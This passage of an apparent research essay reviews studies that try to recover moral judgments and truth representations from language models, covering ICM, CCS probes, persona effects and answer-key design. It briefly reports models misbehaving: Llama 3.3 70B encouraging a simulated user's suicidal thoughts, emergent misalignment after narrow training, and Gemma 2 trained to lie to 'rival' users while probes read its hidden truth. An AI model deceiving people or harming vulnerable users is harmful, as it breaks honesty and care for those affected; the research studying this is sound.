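Alizadeh and colleagues ran ICM on three collections of moral questions, using four pretrained models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, Mistral with 7 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Because ICM is slow, they sampled 2,024 claims from Norm Bank and 1,024 from each of four parts of ETHICS, leaving out virtue ethics. One Norm Bank claim was that it's polite to quit a job with no notice.

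On Norm Bank, ICM reached at least 81% accuracy with every model. When the researchers asked the pretrained models directly, the smaller Llama did barely better than guessing and the larger one got about 75%. The chat versions, trained further to be assistants, also did worse than ICM, even with many worked examples in the prompt. For three of the four models, further training on ICM's labels worked slightly better than training on people's labels.

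The results on ETHICS varied more. The table gives the accuracies that the researchers state, in percent.

| Part of ETHICS | Model | Pretrained model, asked directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 8B | 65 | 86 |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral 7B | 67 | 96 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 8B | about 58 | 80 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 70B | below 80 | 94 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 8B | 52 | 60 |
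| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49 | 60 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 70B | 76 | 82 |

Part of the improvement may have little to do with morality, since Shrivastava and colleagues found that a few examples help a pretrained model even when the labels are random. Alizadeh and colleagues gave worked examples only to the chat models, so their comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of finding coherent labels.

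They attribute the low scores on utilitarianism to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. But the items hardly require this, because each one is a comparison of how pleasant two short experiences are. In one pair, somebody plays hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles each time or gets tired enough to nap without whining. They also prompted the model to say which statement was "more useful" before judging which was more pleasant, and an exhausted parent might answer these two questions differently.

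### How people made the answer keys

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). They paid crowd workers to write short scenarios and others to label them. They kept justice, deontology and short commonsense scenarios only when at least four of five raters agreed on the label. The longer commonsense scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.

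Hendrycks and colleagues designed the dataset to contain no moral dilemmas. They didn't ask for scenarios on divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and they removed highly political and sexual posts. They define commonsense morality as the standards and principles that most people intuitively accept. When they tested GPT-3, an older language model, on justice and deontology, they asked it whether "most people" would believe that something was reasonable to say.

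The four-out-of-five rule removes many disputed questions but keeps errors that nearly everyone shares. If 90% of people would give an item the same label, it has a 92% chance of surviving. If people are evenly split, it has a 38% chance, and its label is then a matter of luck. A benchmark built this way in ancient Athens would have included the claim that owning a slave is not wrong, with very high agreement.

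The rule for utilitarianism was looser. Seven workers ranked the experiences, and a pair was kept if a simple majority agreed with the writer's order. If 60% of people would agree with that order, a pair has a 71% chance of being kept, compared with a 34% chance if at least four of five raters had to agree. The answer key for this part therefore probably contains more pairs that people disagree about, which would lower the scores of any method, however well it measured pleasure.

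In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) assembled the judgments in Norm Bank to train Delphi, a system that predicts what people would say about everyday acts. Delphi classifies "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. It agreed with 92.8% of the crowd's judgments on examples it hadn't seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues concluded that machines need explicit moral teaching.

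Norm Bank includes the commonsense part of ETHICS, so good results on both are not two independent successes. Hendrycks and colleagues present this shared material as a test of knowledge of what *should* be, while Jiang and colleagues present it, with the same labels, as a record of what people *think*.

It also matters whose judgments the labels record. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Norm Bank's judgments come mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Critics objected that Norm Bank's creators presented Delphi as a future source of moral judgment and so blurred the line between describing morality and prescribing it. For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India relabel each short commonsense item in the test set, and the majority's answers matched the original labels 93.9% of the time. They suspect that many of the disagreements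 came from idioms and misunderstandings. The agreement suggests that these labels reflect opinion shared beyond the United States, at least among English speakers, but it covers only questions that the researchers had chosen to be uncontroversial.

### What a high score is evidence for

These answer keys consist of moral judgments that raters agreed on, so a method that perfectly tracked majority opinion would score close to 100%. ICM's 96% with Mistral on commonsense morality is strong evidence that it recovered something very close to majority opinion on such cases.

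Moral truth explains the score equally well if most people are right about these cases. Suppose realism is true and the truth agrees with 99% of the commonsense labels, which is plausible for items such as "I kicked my dog". A perfect readout of moral truth would then score 99% and a perfect readout of majority opinion 100%, and an imperfect version of either could easily score 96%. Moral truth and majority opinion are therefore close to being aliased, which is the statisticians' term for two candidate labels that agree completely on the data.

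If most raters are wrong about a tenth of the items, a perfect readout of moral truth would score only 90%. The benchmark would favour a method that copied their errors, just as training on labels favours the human simulator.

The most informative items would be those where ICM disagreed with the crowd. A score of 96% on 1,024 items leaves about 41 such items. Disagreements scattered across topics would probably be mistakes, but if most concerned the treatment of animals, for example, we might suspect that the method had found a view that differs from the majority's. Alizadeh and colleagues report accuracies but don't examine the individual disagreements.

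The researchers asked whether a model needs people's moral labels before it can make sensible moral judgments, and their evidence on that question is good. The pretrained models had received no assistant training, ICM used no moral labels, and the results mostly matched those of training on labels. If "moral reasoning" means judging everyday situations as people generally would, the models can evidently do it, and GPT-3's poor results in 2021 don't show that later models need explicit moral teaching. The researchers also say that human oversight remains essential.

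Like Wen and colleagues, they answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection to consistency by pointing to mutual predictability. But the benchmarks they chose can't show whether ICM ever selects anything other than the majority opinion.

Alizadeh and colleagues also scaled up the method. They had ICM label 4,000 Norm Bank claims, trained a Mistral-based reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest of a set of about 199,000 examples, and trained a final reward model on all of them. The final model reached between 71.3% and 75.4% accuracy on moral judgments, close to a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-labelled reward model. Label-free training evidently produced a usable assistant, but the accuracy figure again measures agreement with the crowd.

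### Human rights

The third collection's correct answers don't depend directly on crowd workers. It pairs each of 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, such as homeless people and introverts, which gives 8,094 claims. A model makes an error when it fails to affirm a right for a group. On average, the pretrained models failed in 11.97% of cases and the chat models in 9.85%, while ICM's labels failed in 4.1%. The smallest improvements were for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

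The researchers interpret this as a reduction in social bias, and it probably is one, but the test also favors mutual predictability. Once the claims that women, men and immigrants have the right to own property are labeled "true", "true" becomes the predictable label for the same claim about refugees. The correct answers are the same for every group, and ICM gives higher scores to labels that follow this pattern. Coherence matches a widely shared moral principle here, but the principle came from the choice of questions. A set of claims that denied the right to every group would be just as uniform.

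Each claim comes in two forms, one describing the current world ("women have the right to equal pay") and the other an ideal world ("women should have the right to equal pay"). All the models made fewer errors on the ideal form. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a human aspiration against bias, which would reflect what people say they want. A simpler explanation is also possible. Every statement in the ideal form is marked true in the answer key, including "should not be held in slavery or servitude", so a model that labelled everything true would make no errors on this form.

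The current-world form has the opposite problem because its answer is partly a matter of fact. The groups include people from North Korea, and one of the rights is to leave any country, including one's own. Someone who takes "have the right" to mean a legal right there would answer no, and the test would count that answer as bias.

### Pleasantness in embeddings

In 2023, a team at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, tried to read human well-being from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes to represent a whole text. For each pair of experiences in the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, they wrote two texts, one for each order of the experiences. They then subtracted one text's embedding from the other's and applied PCA to the differences.

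With the best combination of model and wording, this single direction identified the more pleasant experience 73.7% of the time. The method used labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "pleasant". BERT-large, an older model, reached 74.6% after training on all the labelled examples. Comparing two experiences in one text worked better than embedding them separately; separate embedding reached 68.4% at best.

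The team tried 14 models and seven wordings, so the best result probably somewhat overstates how well the method works. No wording was best for all the models, and larger models weren't always better. One critic responded that a crude model of pleasure tells us little about what people value, and that finding it in an embedding is no more surprising than finding a direction for how much something resembles a chair. The team replied that whether models learn such a thing is an empirical question. Their result supports the modest conclusion that typical people's preferences are easy to read from a model's embeddings without much supervision, but it doesn't show that the model represents utilitarianism.

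### Harmful and safe statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to pairs of statements, one they call safe, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and one they call harmful, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, which gives four texts per pair. They then trained probes at every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion weights.

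The probes separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy at 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion weights, but at only 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. To check that the probes weren't relying on superficial features, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in pairs that differed by that word. The consistency scores then changed far more than they did between negated and reworded pairs, so the probes seem to respond to the meaning of the negation.

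One of the new measures, the contradiction index, estimates the probability that the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$\mathrm{CI} = p(\text{safe, yes}) \cdot p(\text{harmful, yes}) + p(\text{safe, no}) \cdot p(\text{harmful, no})$$

Low values mean few contradictions. Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate it with simulated scores for two opposite sets of beliefs.

| Probe favours | Safe, yes | Safe, no | Harmful, yes | Harmful, no | Contradiction index |
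|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe statements | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Harmful statements | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The index is nearly the same in both rows, and Sadiekh and colleagues describe the second as internally consistent but pointing in the undesired direction. CCS doesn't determine which end of a probe means "true", so the second row could come from a model that represents the harmful statements as true, or from an ordinary model whose probe has its ends swapped. To choose between these explanations, somebody has to decide which statements are true, and the researchers had already made a related decision when they sorted the statements into safe and harmful.

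Models with instruction tuning or similar further training gave higher accuracy and fewer contradictions. Developers often train such models to reject harmful statements, so the probes may have found what the developers approve of.

### How moral concepts are laid out

Probes trained with labels show what moral information a label-free search could find, but not what it will find. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, holds that human moral judgment draws on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used OLMo models with up to about 7 billion weights and trained one linear probe for each concern to distinguish sentences about it from matched neutral ones.

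All six moral probes were nearly perfect at their best layers, but the test sets were tiny. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was 0.26, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. For six probes of non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, the average was 0.013. The six moral concerns therefore seem to have separate directions with something in common. Reblitz-Richardson warns that this common part may be emotional charge rather than morality, because moral sentences tend to be emotional.

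These probes don't distinguish right from wrong. A sentence about a cruel act and a sentence about a kind one both concern care, and the probe only separates them from sentences that don't. The same limit applies to his work on dilemmas, such as that of a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. Each dilemma's direction overlapped about equally with the two concerns in conflict, and less with the others. He interprets this as a representation of moral tension, not of a judgment already made. But the probes were trained to tell dilemmas from neutral text, so they would not have revealed a judgment even if the model had made one.

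When he clustered the activations of the moral sentences without using the labels, the clusters hardly matched the six concerns. They scored 0.032 at the best layer, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. Labelled probes could identify the concerns almost perfectly, but the concerns were not what varied most between the sentences. A search based on variance that misses these distinctions may also miss a subtler moral feature that a labelled probe could find.

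Evidence is mixed on how closely the layout resembles human moral psychology. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pretraining gives models the same separation between moral concepts that appears in human-labelled language. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of moral foundations theory's broader division between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that bind groups together, but his test was too weak to detect a small effect. We would expect models that learned morality from human writing to closely resemble human moral psychology whether or not people's moral views are correct.

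### A test that could tell the candidates apart

The obvious remedy is to use questions on which the candidate views differ. A researcher would write separate answer keys for majority opinion, a persona and each ethical theory before running the search, then score the method's answers against every key. The next table illustrates this with the four columns of answers to the earlier six questions. Each row assumes that a method has perfectly recovered one view, and gives the number of questions, out of six, on which it would match each key.

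| Method recovers | Majority key | Utilitarian key | Kantian key | Vegan key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people's view | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Utilitarianism | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Strict Kantianism | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Vegan campaigner's view | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A method that recovered utilitarianism would be easy to recognise, but majority opinion and the Kantian differ only on lying to the murderer, so one mistake would be enough to confuse them. Three candidates can give eight possible patterns of yes/no answers, and a good test would contain equally many questions for each pattern, for example 25 of each for a total of 200. A method that perfectly followed one candidate would then match 100% of that candidate's answers and 50% of each of the others', while guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%. Even a method that followed one candidate with 80% accuracy would score well above that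 range.

The majority key should come from a survey of a named population. The theory keys should come from people who know the theories, because if the model under test wrote them, its answers might be compared with its own impression of Kant. The questions also need a clear majority and a sizeable minority, perhaps 70% or 80% agreement. ETHICS is a poor source for these because its Reddit scenarios needed 95% agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 posts on which readers were split, but agreement on those was between 40% and 60%, which is too even for a clear majority. Those posts could still help distinguish a persona from a theory.

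Researchers could also train a labelled probe on each answer key, the control that Farquhar and colleagues used with film reviews. This would show whether a search that returned the majority's answers could have found, for example, the utilitarian ones. They should also repeat the search with several wordings and starting points, because a single confident result would not be enough, as bootstrapping's one-sided verdicts on political claims showed.

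If the method's answers matched only the majority answer key, that would be good evidence that it had recovered majority opinion, including on questions where minorities have the better arguments. If they matched none of the keys, the method might have failed, or it might have found a view that nobody had thought to include. Nobody can write a key for moral truth, so the test could rule out the rival views that have keys but couldn't confirm that whatever remained was the truth.

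Alizadeh and colleagues did not run such a test, and a search of arXiv for work since June 2025 found no study that had. The search did not cover work published only in journals or on forums.

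## Does a language model have a moral view of its own to find?

A search can find moral truth in a language model only if the model represents it, so anyone searching for it needs a reason to think training would produce that representation. Burns offered such a reason for matters of fact in his 2022 companion essay to the CCS work, and some parts of his argument apply to ethics better than others.

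### A short list of features

Burns imagined a future model that predicts text and knows more than any person. Its prompt contains a dozen scientific questions that no human can answer, each followed by the correct answer, and then one more question. Burns expected the model to continue with another correct answer, because a text that has been right so far will probably go on being right. To do so, the model has to represent whether each answer is true, much as it represents the sentiment of a review in order to predict how the review will end. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true".

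Burns also expected a capable model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. Representing whether a statement is true or whether people would believe it is often useful, but representing whether Bill Gates would believe it rarely is, unless the prompt mentions him. Researchers could then list the features by repeating a search like CCS, each time looking for one uncorrelated with those already found. Choosing among $n$ features takes $\log_2 n$ yes-or-no decisions. Burns imagined needing one to three, enough for two to eight features, and thought that even ten, enough for 1,024, would not be very different.

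To make the last choice without labels, he proposed using questions that only the model can answer. The feature for human opinion should score these near 50%, since people don't know the answers, while the feature for the model's own view should be confident. This works badly in ethics. The feature for human opinion might well score hard moral questions near 50%, because people disagree, but the confident features would include those of every dogmatic speaker the model can imitate, such as a simple utilitarian who has no doubts about killing one patient to save five.

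Farquhar and colleagues reject the short list of belief features because they expect a model to have features for the beliefs of many groups and famous people. Burns could reply that a model needs such features only when the prompt calls for them, and the prompts in Farquhar's experiments did mention a character, Alice. So they disagree partly about what a model represents when the prompt doesn't say who is speaking.

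Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) provide some evidence on this question from American politics in *Persona Perspectives*. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for 9,493 common words and built one direction from "conservative" to "liberal" and another from "bad" to "good". When they didn't tell the model who was speaking, a word's position on one direction was almost unrelated to its position on the other (a correlation of 0.02). When they told it to respond as a liberal Democrat, words near the liberal end also lay near "good" (0.75). When they told it to respond as a conservative Republican, words near the conservative end lay near "good" instead (0.79). Seven other models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, changed in similar ways.

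This fits Burns's expectation that a partisan's values appear mainly on request, but it is a problem for his plan because a short list of features can still represent many moral views. Someone who listed the features without a persona in the prompt might find a single direction for "good" and never learn that what the model represents as good depends on the speaker.

### What would moral truth help to predict?

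A stronger claim than Farquhar and colleagues' is that a model trained only to predict human text contains nothing except simulated speakers. On this view, the closest thing it has to its own knowledge is a pooled human opinion, which it computes first and then adjusts to the speaker it is simulating.

This seems too strong for physical facts. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Many physicians rejected his explanation that doctors had been carrying the disease from the dissecting room. A model trained on the hospital's records would still predict the deaths better if it represented whether the doctors' hands were contaminated, because contamination affected the recorded deaths whatever physicians believed about it.

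We can state this more exactly. Let $T$ be the text, $F$ the fact, and $B$ everything people believe about $F$. The value of representing $F$ for someone who already represents $B$ is at most

$$I(T; F \mid B),$$

the conditional mutual information, which is the average number of bits that learning $F$ saves in predicting $T$ once $B$ is known. For the contaminated hands it is greater than zero.

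Now let $F$ be the wrongness of bear-baiting, in which people set dogs on a chained bear for entertainment. The British archives contain advertisements for bear-baiting, sermons against it, and the act of Parliament that banned it in 1835. The advertisements depend on what the public enjoyed, the sermons on what preachers believed, and the act on what members of Parliament believed and wanted. Descriptions of the fights depend on what happened to the bears. It is hard to name a sentence that depends on the wrongness of bear-baiting except through facts like these.

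A realist can reply that moral facts shape beliefs. Perhaps the injustice of slavery helped to cause revolts and eventually abolition. If so, a model that had read only texts from 1750 could use moral truth to predict the opinions of 1850. But the suffering and anger of enslaved people would predict the revolts just as well, and a model can represent these without representing injustice.

The realist might then compare injustice to temperature. The motion of a gas's molecules fixes its temperature, but temperature is still worth representing because nobody can track every molecule. Injustice might similarly be a useful summary of countless facts about who suffers and why. I think this is the realist's best argument from prediction, but the most useful summary for predicting revolts is probably how much people resent their treatment. That summary would leave out wrongs done to victims that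 can't revolt or write, such as bears. Whether moral facts have any effects depends on what kind of facts they are.

Tracking truth can also help a model predict text, because true statements tend to appear together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a one-layer model, trained on data in which true statements appeared with other true ones and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period it learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions. They report a matching pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

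Moral statements also appear together, but mostly because of who is speaking. A text that condemns eating meat is likely to condemn fur too. The same mechanism would therefore produce a feature for each common moral outlook. It would produce one for moral truth only if people who are right about one moral question tend to be right about others, and no recognisable outlook explains that pattern.

Burns's prompt of correct answers has the same problem. Suppose someone in the early nineteenth century had given a text predictor a list of opinions that were ahead of their time, including that slavery is wrong and that the suffering of animals matters. The model might best predict the next opinion by recognising the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held both. But Bentham also thought that killing a newborn baby with its parents' consent did very little harm. If infanticide came next on the list,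 the model could predict his answer perfectly, and that would show only that it had learned his views.

A model predicts text better if it represents physical facts and moral opinions, but representing moral truth separately would help it little. It might still do so as a by-product, for example if predicting what careful philosophers will conclude requires working through moral arguments to the end. The pretrained models that Alizadeh and colleagues searched had learned only from text, so a close match with crowd opinion is about what we would expect.

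### Three meanings of "the model's moral belief"

The assistants people use have had further training after pretraining, which might give them moral views they lacked before. But "the model's moral belief" can mean several things.

A language model's "own moral view" might mean the answers that the assistant gives reliably. If the assistant tells everyone who asks that eating meat is a personal choice, then that is its belief in this sense. The phrase might instead mean a context-independent feature, which keeps the same value for "eating meat is wrong" whether the model is speaking as the assistant, a butcher or a vegan campaigner. Or it might mean a guiding feature, one that affects what the model does. If a researcher altered such a feature, the model might start suggesting meatless recipes to users who ask for dinner ideas.

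A language model's moral statements, internal representations and behavior can be inconsistent with each other. For example, the assistant could call eating meat a personal choice because its developers trained it to, while a context-independent feature represented that most people approve of eating meat, and neither affected which recipes it chose.

### Reliable answers

According to *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a genuine character would require values and preferences that are stable across situations and over time. Developers try to produce such a character. According to *Open Character Training* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI train their assistants towards traits the companies choose, and OpenAI publishes a list of its choices. If the training succeeds, a method that recovers the assistant's moral view has recovered, at least in part, what the company wanted.

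The assistant's view may also come from the people whose writing the model learned from. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that assistant training builds the assistant's persona from fragments of many speakers. If so, the assistant would inherit whatever values those fragments contain. *Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some support for such a connection. It found that further training on third-person stories about human characters could pass the characters' traits on to the assistant, even though the stories contained no direct evidence about the assistant.

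In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the assistant among the other characters a model can play. They instructed three models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, to act as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the activations while the models answered questions. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the assistant, which lay almost at the end of this dimension. One of the three models, Gemma 2, was available in its pretrained form, and its main dimensions were nearly identical before assistant training. This training seems to move the model to a place among characters it could already play.

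The models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and other ordinary tasks, but drifted away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that the training only loosely ties a model to its assistant persona.

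Smaller changes can also affect moral answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes a set of 60 texts and images that are irrelevant to the moral question. Adding them to the prompt could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. The ordinary assistants gave more weight to care and fairness than to authority and purity. After further training on insecure code, most models rated all the foundations highly and distinguished less between them, although the code had no obvious connection to ethics.

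Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the same questionnaire to 15 models playing various characters. The models differed more than tenfold in how steadily they answered within one character, and this depended almost entirely on model family. They differed much less in how far their answers moved from one character to another, with the most changeable model only 1.6 times as changeable as the least. Developers seem able to influence steadiness. But steady answers from a character are not evidence that the character is right, since a fanatic would also answer steadily.

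### A feature that stays the same when the speaker changes

Some of the best evidence for context-independent features comes from models trained to make mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight pretrained models and twelve tasks. Each model answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", for example, the model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

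The researchers then trained probes on Alice's prompts, with her correct answers as labels, and applied them to Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would have reproduced Bob's errors, but probes on the middle layers mostly gave the correct answers. Mallen and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0% is the performance of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 100% is that of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe scored 89%, and it still scored 75% when trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest.

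These models evidently kept a representation of the correct sum while giving the wrong one. They had presumably learned some arithmetic before the researchers added Bob's errors with a small adjustment to the weights, which makes the result less surprising. Because Alice was always right, the probes might have reported "what Alice would say" in Bob's prompts, and the researchers could not have distinguished that from the correct answer. This doesn't matter in arithmetic, but to run the same experiment on moral questions, a researcher would have to decide whose opinions Alice should have.

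Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested what happens when a model plays a whole character. They used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures such as Charles Darwin and five of them typical people of an era. For each persona, they collected claims that are now known to be false but that the persona would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They trained truth probes on ordinary factual statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

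When the prompt included a written description of the character, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character, but its representation of truth hardly changed. The next table shows the different effects of three kinds of further training. The first used 300 question-and-answer examples in the character's voice. The second, called character training, used a written constitution for the character and then the model's own descriptions of itself. The third involved no historical character and trained the model on bad medical advice. This produced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general.

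| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score of the false claims | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character examples | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

For the last two columns, the researchers made it appear that the model had already asserted a claim, then either told it that many experts disagreed or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The claims differed between rows. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment is for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators, where that training had its largest effect.

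A model can play Darwin fluently without representing his mistakes as true, and some kinds of training change what a model represents as true more than others do. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may register how plausible or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model represents it as true. After training on in-character examples, claims such as those about the aether scored 0.43 on average, but only 0.05 of that came from the training, so they had already scored well above ordinary falsehoods.

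The design also depends on knowing which of the persona's claims are false. A researcher could include Aristotle's view that some people are slaves by nature, which most of us would call false. Contested moral questions are harder, and the evidence for a stable feature is much weaker there. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes on 8,000 descriptions of uncontroversial actions, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick, with no persona in the prompt. They then applied the probes to 300 actions on controversial topics, including abortion and gun ownership, while the model played a liberal or a conservative. The probes gave politically slanted moral ratings that depended on the persona.

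These results aren't enough to conclude that models have a context-independent feature for the aether but none for abortion, because the two studies differ in more than topic. Kozlowski and colleagues took their readings at the last point before the model answers, where a persona has the largest effect, so their probes may partly have detected the answer the model was about to give.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found something similar without a political persona. They fitted one direction to factual questions and another to ethical ones in the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3, then told the model that it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges, both directions had reversed, so that unethical answers scored as ethical. The researchers suspected that the directions had only ever tracked which answer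 fit the situation, rather than facts or ethics.

They therefore fitted a more robust direction for factual questions by including opposite-day examples in the training data. Its scores for basic science questions stayed stable over long conversations, but when the conversation was about whether the model is conscious, its scores for questions about consciousness reversed. Replaying a conversation written by another model had a similar effect, while a science-fiction story that the prompt clearly labelled as fiction had a much weaker effect. If the same holds for ethics, a long discussion of animal suffering might change a probe's scores for questions about eating meat, and it would be unclear whether the model had been persuaded or had only taken on a new role.

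### A feature that guides choices

Finding a feature that guides a model's behaviour requires an intervention, such as the one Lu and colleagues made. When they pushed a model's activations towards the assistant end of their main dimension, it became more helpful and less harmful. When they pushed the other way, it took on other identities more readily. Keeping the activations within their normal range reduced harmful responses without making the model less capable. The feature clearly affects moral conduct, but it represents how closely the model's current character resembles the assistant, not whether an act is wrong.

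Probes for truth are less closely linked to behaviour. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, the correlation between a claim's probe score and whether the model would stand by it was only 0.21. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing a model along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so a feature that guides choices at the start may not do so later.

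A feature that reliably guides a model's choices could still be something other than a moral belief. Suppose one assistant refuses to help with a poisoning because it represents the act as wrong, and another refuses because it represents that its trainers would disapprove. They would make the same choices wherever wrongness and the trainers' disapproval coincide. Intervening on the features could show which one each assistant uses, but only if researchers could already tell the two features apart.

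## Could a few trusted moral judgments pick out the right feature?

Although nobody can list every moral truth, most people could list a few, such as that kidnapping a child for ransom is wrong and that returning a lost wallet isn't. A researcher could use such cases as anchors, meaning cases whose answers she takes as known, and keep only the candidate features that classify them correctly. Knight defends a similar reliance on judgment in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, arguing that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification of them has to rest on human judgment somewhere.

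### How much an anchor buys

If $n$ yes-or-no questions are logically independent, there are $2^n$ possible columns of answers, and fixing $k$ answers leaves $2^{n-k}$. For example, fixing the answer on kidnapping leaves 32 of the 64 columns for the six questions in the earlier table. For any question without an anchor, the answer is yes in exactly half of the remaining columns. Anchors therefore give no information about the other questions unless something else connects them. A linear probe on a wide model connects them only weakly when there are few questions, because it can fit almost any column.

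Trusted judgments are much better at picking out the right feature when the researcher already has a short list of candidates, as Burns hoped would be the case. Each well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining candidates, so about $\log_2 m$ answers are enough to pick one from a list of $m$, and twenty answers can pick one from about a million.

She can tell the four views in the table apart (most people's, the utilitarian's, the Kantian's and the vegan campaigner's) with two answers if she picks the second question after seeing the first answer. She first asks whether eating meat is wrong. If the answer is yes, the utilitarian's and the vegan campaigner's views remain, and the question about killing one patient for organs separates them. If the answer is no, most people's view and the Kantian's remain, and the question about lying to the murderer separates them. If she had to choose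 all her questions in advance, she would need three, because eating meat is the only one of the six questions that splits the four views evenly.

Badly chosen anchors eliminate far fewer candidates. The kidnapping question eliminates none of the four views. At worst, each question separates only one candidate from the rest, so choosing among 1,024 candidates could take 1,023 answers instead of ten. Random questions are also slow to eliminate a rival that is usually right. A rival that agrees with the moral truth on 95% of questions has a 36% chance of passing twenty random anchors, and it takes 59 anchors to bring that chance below 5%.

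The anchors also have to be correct, since a wrong one eliminates the true feature. Twenty anchors that each have a 95% chance of being correct have only a 36% chance of all being correct, if their errors are independent. A sensible researcher would therefore keep candidates that miss one or two anchors. But the most useful anchors are questions on which the candidates disagree, and people usually disagree about those too, so the researcher will be least sure of their answers.

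### Fitting where two labels agree

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested what happens when labelled cases can't separate two candidates. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret value, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial so that the letter alone carries no information. In training, the model earned 1 point for a true answer to an ally and 1.5 for a false answer to a rival, and lost points for the opposite behaviour.

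On ally trials, the true value is always the same as the answer the game prescribes, so a probe for truth fitted on these trials uses the same labels as a probe for the prescribed answer. The two probes are therefore the same. The labels differ only on rival trials.

After training, the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 lied on every rival trial that Jayabahu evaluated. A probe fitted on ally trials got an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on the rival trials, averaged over three training runs. It ranked the true values almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on both kinds of trial, with the true values as labels, it scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not mean that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

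The low score follows the labels exactly. For any fixed set of scores, reversing all the labels turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$. On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the reverse of the truth, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

The probe that scored 0.006 for truth therefore scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A thousand more ally trials would not have helped the researcher decide whether to read the probe as tracking truth or the prescribed answer, because the two labels would have agreed on all of them.

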